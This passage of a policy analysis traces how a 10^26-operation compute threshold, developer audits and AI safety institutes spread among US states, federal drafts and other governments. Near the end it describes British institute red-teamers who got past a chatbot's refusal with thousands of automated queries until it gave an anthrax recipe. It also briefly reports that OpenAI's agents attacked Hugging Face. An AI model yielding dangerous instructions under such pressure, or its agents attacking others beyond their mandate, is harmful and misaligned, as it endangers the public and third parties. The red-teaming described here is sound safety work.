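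New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act's first version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, much like SB 1047. IBM and Meta opposed the bill as unworkable for small developers, according to PYMNTS. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, answered that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models.

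Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on the bill when California's became law. New York governors can negotiate amendments to a bill that the legislature has already passed, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested in October 2025 that she might use this power to bring the two laws closer together. It argued that matching laws would be easier to defend against the charge that states were creating a "patchwork" that Congress had to override. It had also predicted that Newsom's signature would make it politically easier for Hochul to sign.

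Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes the result as closely aligned with SB 53. California's revenue test replaced the cost test. Announcing the law, Hochul said it built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. Her statement, the change in the text and the order of events all support the conclusion that New York revised its bill to match SB 53.

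Illinois legislators then had two matching laws to work from. According to a law-firm summary on the legal news site Mondaq, California's law was a model for SB 315. Illinois kept both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Its main changes were the annual audit and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

The template has spread beyond the states that enacted it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Utah's HB 286 repeated both the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google sales manager.

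The threshold reappeared in a federal proposal in June 2026. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The text released by Trahan's office defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". California's statute has the same three conditions in the same words and order. The phrase from Biden's order about integer or floating-point operations appears three definitions later in the bill.

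| Text | Date | Training compute | Money test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Above 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Passed June 2025 | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Superseded by the amended version |
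| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed December 2025 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Law |
| Utah HB 286 | Early 2026 | Above 10^26 | Revenue of at least $500 million for heavier duties | Died in the state Senate |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Split into separate bills |
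| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Above 10^26 | Duties vary with the developer's size | In committee |

### Why everyone kept the number

Legislators are unlikely to have kept the 10^26 threshold because they had learned that it worked. None of them could have had much evidence on whether it picks out the models that need watching. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, SB 1047 never took effect, and California's SB 53 was not yet in force when Hochul signed New York's law. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, less than five months after SB 53 took effect.

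Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In nearly three years, none of the drafters in this lineage has raised or lowered the threshold. If legislators had been adjusting it to evidence, one might expect some of them to have raised it to keep the number of covered models small, or lowered it because developers were getting more out of each operation.

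Other states learned from Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and later signature of SB 53 that a governor who had rejected a liability bill could still accept a transparency bill with the same compute threshold. This lesson was limited to politics, and it explains why they copied SB 53 instead of SB 1047.

Industry demand for uniform rules explains more, particularly in New York and Illinois. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". It published its own governance framework, designed to fit all three laws, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. Matching laws let the company run one compliance programme for all three. But the endorsement shows only that OpenAI liked the result. IBM and Meta, by contrast, fought the RAISE Act, and Engine, which speaks for startups, complains that a standard designed around the largest models still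 affects the small firms that build on them.

The demand for uniformity also doesn't explain why the common figure is 10^26. Companies would save just as much paperwork if every state used 5 × 10^25. They might prefer a higher threshold because it covers fewer of their models, which could help explain why no American legislature adopted the European figure.

The simplest explanation for the number is that it was a convenient default. It was round, a president had already used it, and in 2023 it was high enough that hardly anyone exceeded it. A legislator who kept it did not have to defend a new calculation. The number stayed the same after the order it came from was revoked, the first bill to copy it was vetoed, the focus moved from liability to transparency, and a revenue test replaced a cost test. DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation under uncertainty fits this history well, but the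 explanation is still an inference from the pattern. Hochul, Bores and OpenAI spoke about the laws as a whole or the companies they would cover, and none of those statements explains why the threshold is 10^26.

Drafters probably kept the 10^26 threshold because they had no better figure. They probably made their other definitions match because consistent laws were easier for companies to follow and for states to defend against the federal government.

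### Is training compute still a useful filter?

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 has become stronger since he made it. Training compute matters because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a threshold can burden developers whose work is nowhere near the frontier and miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through efficient training.

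Harned describes several ways a capable system could stay below the threshold. In one experiment, researchers combined six openly available models, each below 10^26, and the combination outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. It isn't clear whose training compute a regulator should count in such a case. Another method is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. A company could keep the teacher out of Europe and sell only the student there, although the Commission might be able to prevent this by using its power to classify models by other criteria.

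Another difficulty is that the thresholds count only the computation used to train a model. A company can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when somebody uses it, and none of these statutes count that computation.

Pistillo and colleagues accept that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk but defend it as a starting point. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Because frontier training costs so much, a compute threshold also excludes universities, small companies and individual researchers without anyone having to examine them. They argue that the threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with evaluations to follow for the models above it, and that governments should have a way to update it.

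Calling the threshold a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, because a false alarm mostly means extra paperwork. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the evaluations that would reveal the problem. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. California's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent provision, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however capable it turns out to be.

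California can revise the definition, but only slowly. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute approves of mandated transparency because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". That argument supports letting companies write their own safety frameworks, but it also counts against leaving the compute threshold fixed at a figure from 2023.

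### Washington's response

The federal government, which introduced the threshold, no longer uses it for this purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to frontier models, according to an article on Mondaq about the congressional draft. The order contains no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. An official can revise such a definition without waiting for a legislature and can take account of what a model does. But a company can't tell from the order alone whether its next model will be covered.

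The administration and its allies have meanwhile tried to stop states from making AI laws through preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill but withdrew it after public opposition, as Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* recounts.

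Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

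Federal pressure worked better in Utah. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it unfixable. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia later unseated a senator in a primary, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back. The administration could not stop New York or Illinois, where Democrats govern.

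Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have made much of the states' approach national law. In exchange, for three years states could not have regulated how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In addition, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The sponsors then divided the package into bills for different committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

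The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, has a narrower clause, Section 9(b), which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

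By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's bill through the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell has a rival framework. Londono (2026) assesses it for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* and argues that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state law.

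The choice between a ceiling and a floor will affect whether states can move the threshold. Under the original Section 9(b), a state that lowered its threshold to the European 10^25 would probably be imposing new obligations on the newly covered developers, and the clause would bar those obligations. Under a floor, the state could argue that its law is more protective because it covers more models. Trahan's summary does not specify who would judge that claim.

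## How have audits of AI developers spread?

Legislators kept the 10^26 threshold in almost every bill but have been much less consistent about audits. California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, while Illinois legislators added one to SB 315. Companies have since promised audits and outside evaluations that no law requires. The first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028, so the best evidence of how an audit requirement works comes from New York City's older, narrower law on hiring software.

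### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants that software will assess them. These duties fall on the employer, but most employers lease the software from a vendor, and their auditors typically can't examine the vendor's system or training data directly.

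The auditor's main task is to compare how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software scores 0.4 satisfies this part of the law by posting the figure, though it may be liable under other laws.

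In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit report and 13 that had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

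Employers could be complying with the law despite the low numbers. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no software that the law covers.

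The published results also looked surprisingly good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Some of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may have been rational, since a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the most the city could fine an employer for one continuing violation was $547,500 a year. The study's figures were what one would expect if employers had hidden bad results, but the study could not show that they had.

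A harsher official review followed in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff had called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

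Those 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits, so the department was checking companies that had at least tried to comply. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for violators that no one had complained about. (Their firm sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.) The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though under this law an outsider would see little evidence either way.

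*Null Compliance* attributed some of this passivity to the law, which it said gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department had that power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, a city that copied the law word for word could still enforce it much better.

Other places had reason to be wary of copying New York's law. Illinois's 2024 amendment to its Human Rights Act prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and required employers to notify workers, but it did not require an independent audit. Some of the people offering lessons from New York also have an interest in more such laws. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who both work for a company that sells software for complying with New York's law, describe the law's weaknesses in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* to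 help other cities and states write similar ones.

The connection between Local Law 144 and later audits of AI developers is weak. New York City and Illinois both require an auditor with no financial stake in the client, but financial auditing had such rules long before either law, so each may have borrowed from it separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Anyone writing a law on frontier developers has to settle the same questions, even without drawing on Local Law 144.

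### The Illinois audit and its forerunners

In the European Union, external testing focuses more on AI models than on the companies that develop them. Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test models that pose systemic risk and to have independent external evaluators test them too. They can skip the external testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

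The audit duty in Illinois came from an earlier bill in the same state. In February 2025 Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) in the Illinois General Assembly. It would have made developers hire "a reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year to report on whether they had followed their own safety and security protocols. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* names Didech as the House sponsor of SB 315, the bill that became law.

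Didech's earlier bill makes it less likely that Illinois took its audit requirement from the draft of SB 53. California's vetoed SB 1047 is a more likely original source. It too required a "safety and security protocol", in those words, and annual third-party audits. Illinois therefore seems to have adopted a duty that California's governor had rejected and attached it to the transparency rules he later accepted. Nobody had carried out an audit under any of these bills, so legislators could not have learned from one whether audits make AI safer.

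Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in California or New York law. PYMNTS, citing the Associated Press, reports that New York requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough, but the law firm's comparison is probably more reliable. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety and must check compliance with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. The audit report must cover any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

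The Act also covers evaluations, but less strictly than audits. According to the National Law Review, a large developer's framework must address its use of independent evaluators, and its report on a new model must summarise how far they were involved. A developer could apparently report that they played no part, but it would still have to undergo the audit, which examines the company whether or not an outsider has tested the model.

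In Illinois, the duty to have a framework and the audit duty both begin on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will be checking a requirement that has only just come into force. They should still have frameworks to review, because California already requires the same companies to publish them.

### California regulates the auditors first

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any AI developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies may hire one at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm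 caused by an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

In an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the person harmed would have had to prove otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer. Legislators removed the presumption but left the scheme voluntary, so a company now has much less reason to volunteer for an audit.

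The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor's report must describe any deficiencies, whether the company followed its own safety protocols, and anything the auditor could not check for lack of access. The report goes to the company that commissioned it, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the law's final text and earlier versions.

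AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

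California's legislators borrowed explicitly from financial auditing. Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the professional code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants automatically meets the rules on independence and most of those on reporting. If the state agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, California's Board of Accountancy investigates. SB 813 also tells the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, and Hooper Lundy report that Illinois requires its audits to follow accepted auditing standards. California's legislators moved existing professional rules into a new field, a legal transplant between subjects instead of countries. They could do this without evidence that the rules suit AI, because accountants already had a code, a licensing board and a reputation.

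Campaigners for AI audits use the same comparison. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The example shows that a bad audit can ruin the auditor, but also that the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving false accounts for a paying client.

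### Who carried the idea between governments

The Transparency Coalition's work also helps fill a gap in the evidence for borrowing between Illinois and California. The group says members of its team commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the two California bills. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the group among the supporters of AB 1405. This is direct evidence that the same people were advising legislators in both states, but it doesn't show that the group wrote any clause that became law, and advocacy groups have reason to exaggerate their influence.

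The phrase "independent verification organization" has spread further. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in January, lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model of private verification. Virginia passed HB 797 the same year, directing a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license such organisations. In June the phrase appeared in the Great American AI Act, the congressional discussion draft. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the organisations under the draft, and they would then audit large developers' compliance and assess the risk mitigation measures in the developers' frameworks.

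Three governments are unlikely to have independently chosen such an unusual name within six months. Virginia was considering its bill while California was still amending its own, so both may have got the idea from the same promoters. California designates the organisations but leaves companies free to ignore them, whereas the federal draft would have given licensed auditors a part in enforcing a national law. Virginia may also be competing for business, since the Transparency Coalition suggests that a licensing scheme could attract verification start-ups to the state.

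Companies made their own promises in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

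OpenAI's promise is a clear case of one company following another, since Altman said he was matching Anthropic's commitment. It is not policy diffusion, because no government made a decision. The accord may owe more to a shock that affected everyone. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which drew attention to the lack of outside checks. The attack can't explain the Illinois audit, because legislators approved it in May.

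### An audit against what?

These arrangements have the same or similar names but serve at least two purposes: checking a company against its own promises, and checking the company or its model against a standard set by someone else.

Didech's first bill in Illinois is the purest example of an audit against a company's own promises. The developer would have written the protocol, and the auditor would have checked whether the developer followed it. This kind of audit can catch a company that announces a test and then skips it. But it is easier to pass for a company that promises less, and easier still if the promises are vague. A framework that promises "appropriate testing before release" gives an auditor much less to check than one that names the tests and the result that would stop a release.

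An audit against an outside standard avoids this problem, but the standard has to exist first. The Transparency Coalition calls the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, the only generally recognised standard for AI, and using it is voluntary. AB 1405 also allows for a shortage of standards, requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An earlier version of SB 813 counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final definition covers only audits of the controls needed to comply with state law.

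SB 315 combines the two kinds. The Act sets the subjects a framework must cover, so an auditor can object if one is missing, but the developer decides most of what the framework promises on each subject. Local Law 144 fits neither kind well, because the city prescribed the measurement but not which results are acceptable.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Standard | Access | What becomes public | Penalty |
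|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer | A set calculation with no pass mark | Left to the auditor to arrange | Summary of results | Up to $1,500 per violation per day, but none for a poor ratio |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Tests of the model's systemic risks | Enough access to test the model | Summaries where needed for safety | None under the Code; fines for breaching the AI Act |
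| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | The Act's rules for frameworks, and the developer's own framework | The Act sets access requirements | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for having no audit or breaking the framework |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | No guarantee, but the auditor must report gaps | Details of the auditor, not the audit report | For auditors only: removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
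| Great American AI Act, draft | Federal agency licenses the auditors | The Act's rules and the developer's measures against risk | – | – | – |
| White House accord and embedded evaluators | Company agrees to bring in outsiders | None set by law | No legal guarantee, though embedded evaluators would work inside the company | No legal duty to publish | None for breaking the promise itself |

Mondaq's summary of the federal draft doesn't cover the last three columns. No public authority chooses the auditor for a particular company under any of the other arrangements. An unfavourable audit doesn't by itself lead to a penalty under the three state and city schemes.

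Embedding evaluators inside a company could prove the most intrusive arrangement, because they can see decisions that never reach a written report, but it is also the one a company can end most easily.

### Do audits spread because companies can live with them?

Some evidence suggests that AI developers are willing to accept audits. OpenAI supported SB 315. AB 1405 had no formal opposition when the Assembly's privacy committee analysed it, though the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had written that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were expensive. For a large developer, an audit costs little compared with training a model, and a good report is useful when a customer, insurer or court asks about safety. Audits are also much easier to accept when a bad result doesn't keep a model off the market.

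Industry did not agree on the Illinois audit, however. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to it, and *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa) also reports that trade groups opposed the bill. The laws that pass are also a biased sample. Many companies fought SB 1047, which combined annual audits with new grounds for suing developers, and Newsom vetoed it. If governors and legislators stop the bills that companies oppose most strongly, the audits that survive will tend to be ones that companies can tolerate. That doesn't mean that companies wanted those audits, or that the audits spread because companies accepted them.

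Supporters of audits can reply that a mild law makes a stricter one easier to pass. A legislature that wants to require audits today has to create a profession, decide who may practise it and persuade companies to let outsiders in. By 2029 California will have registered auditors and published criteria. It could then make audits compulsory by amending SB 53. Legislators could use the auditors' lists of what they could not examine to see where the law needs to guarantee access. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, takes a similar view in MLex (2026), calling the two California laws a first step and predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

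New York City's experience gives some reason to doubt the argument that a mild audit law leads to a stronger one. The city's law created a market for bias auditors in 2023 but did not lead to a stronger version in its first two and a half years. When the Comptroller reported at the end of 2025, the law still set no pass mark, and the department enforcing it then promised to handle complaints better but not to search more widely for violators. The auditors may not push for much more, because they earn money when more companies need audits but may lose clients if they ask for stricter ones. New York is only one city, and the department said it was short of money, but no other place has had such a law long enough to test the argument.

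Companies' acceptance therefore explains fairly well why legislators pass the audit requirements they do, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen to those requirements later. The prediction that they will become stricter depends on legislators returning to the subject, perhaps after an incident that an audit should have caught.

### Who would do the audits?

The Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and few people have it outside the AI companies and the government bodies that test models. The EU Code makes an exception for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The state has little time before Illinois starts competing for the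 same auditors.

A shortage of auditors also makes their independence harder to protect. The people best able to judge a developer's safety work have often done it themselves, and may want to do it again for much better pay. California dropped a rule against auditors joining a client in the year after an audit, which would have reduced this temptation but also made auditing less attractive to the experts the state needs.

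How auditors are chosen and paid can matter more than what the law says about their integrity. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, that Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still choose a different auditor the following year.

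A public agency would need money to run a central fund or random assignment. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency in charge of the state's register estimated that an earlier and simpler version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Inspectors also have to use the public expertise available to them. New York City's office of technology could have helped the city's inspectors review bias audits, but the Comptroller found that they did not consult it.

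Poorer countries have less money and fewer specialists for AI audits. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, addresses this gap in *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026). Many of these countries also have no frontier developer. New York City faced a smaller version of this problem because it could regulate local employers but not the distant vendors that built their software. A country without a frontier developer could require an audit before a model is sold there. But the auditor would still need access to the developer's staff and records abroad, and the developer might prefer to leave a small market.

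Such a country could instead accept audits done elsewhere. SB 813 directs California's agency to avoid duplication, where practicable, by accepting audits prepared under substantially similar requirements. The government would not have to train its own auditors, and the developer would have little reason to refuse. But the audit would check whether the developer followed another legislature's rules, and the public might see only the redacted version.

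## Why did so many governments set up AI safety institutes?

A government that doesn't want to rely on private auditors can test AI models itself. In November 2023, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to do this, and by October 2024 seven jurisdictions had a body of roughly this kind.

The British institute looks for dangerous failures in AI models and tells developers about them so that they can fix them. One of its teams recently tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the researchers used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it gave them a recipe, as The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes. The institute has no power to approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* points out.

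### The British institute and the first copies

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Japan followed in February 2024.

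*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls these three the first wave and concludes that the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced all of them. All three were technical bodies inside government that worked on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general and had no regulatory powers. Evaluations were their central activity, but they also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other governments.

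The study compared them with four other bodies that played a similar part:

| Jurisdiction | Body | Funding reported in 2024 | How it compared with the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 | First wave |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | First wave |
| European Union | AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Distinct, because it also regulates |
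| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up in 2022 | Potentially similar |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Potentially similar |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear | Possibly the start of a new trend |

Later founders changed the model. The EU's AI Office runs evaluations but also enforces the AI Act. Singapore gave the job to a research centre it already had. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Canada, France and India assembled coalitions of existing institutions instead of creating a new one. The subject matter also widened, with some institutes working mainly on privacy, bias or harmful content and others on catastrophic risks. Araujo and colleagues expected that a version with more emphasis on innovation might appeal to developing countries. In India, for example,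 people discussing AI were more concerned with health, education and agriculture.

The institutes' lack of regulatory power was the feature that varied least between countries. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* names the EU's AI Office as the only exception among the institutes set up by the time it was published. Lacking this power probably helped the model spread, because a government can usually open a testing body without passing a law or imposing a duty on any company. A minister can therefore announce one quickly, and few companies have reason to object.

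### Did governments learn from Britain or imitate it?

The other early founders probably did not learn from Britain's results, because there was too little time. The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain. South Korea and Singapore presented theirs at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when the British institute was six months old. They could have learned from Britain that a government could recruit AI researchers, but it was too early to know whether the institute's testing made AI safer.

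Cavanaugh and Camilleri take a more favourable view in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help and partly in recognition of the British institute's success. The help is good evidence of British influence, but the institute's success is a less convincing explanation for the institutes that governments announced in the first six months.

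Another possible explanation is that each government decided separately that it needed experts, after generative AI alarmed many of them at about the same time. But this doesn't explain why several chose the name "AI Safety Institute" or announced their plans at the same few summits. Summits explain the timing better, because a government that attends one wants something to announce, and the host had already designed a suitable institution. However, a summit may affect only when a government announces a decision it has already made.

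Membership of the institutes' international network is a better test. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Three of the ten members (Australia, Kenya and South Korea) were not among the seven jurisdictions that Araujo and colleagues had counted a month earlier. South Korea had announced its institute but may not have had it running. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that Australia created its institute only later, so it joined the network before it had one.

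Governments committed to cooperating through such a network before they knew what the work would be. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that the Seoul Statement, which proposed the network, called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes without defining specific goals or mechanisms. Governments did have a practical reason to join, because models cross borders and a government that wants to take part in joint tests needs somebody who can run them. But if this was the main motive, one would expect them to have agreed early on what the members would do together. Their early commitment fits a wish to belong better than a need for a testing partner.

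The practical reason became stronger once the institutes started work. Members held joint testing exercises, and several national institutes now use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. Australia's agreement with Britain includes joint research and staff exchanges. Australia had far more to learn from than Japan did in early 2024, because the British institute had since tested many models and published its methods.

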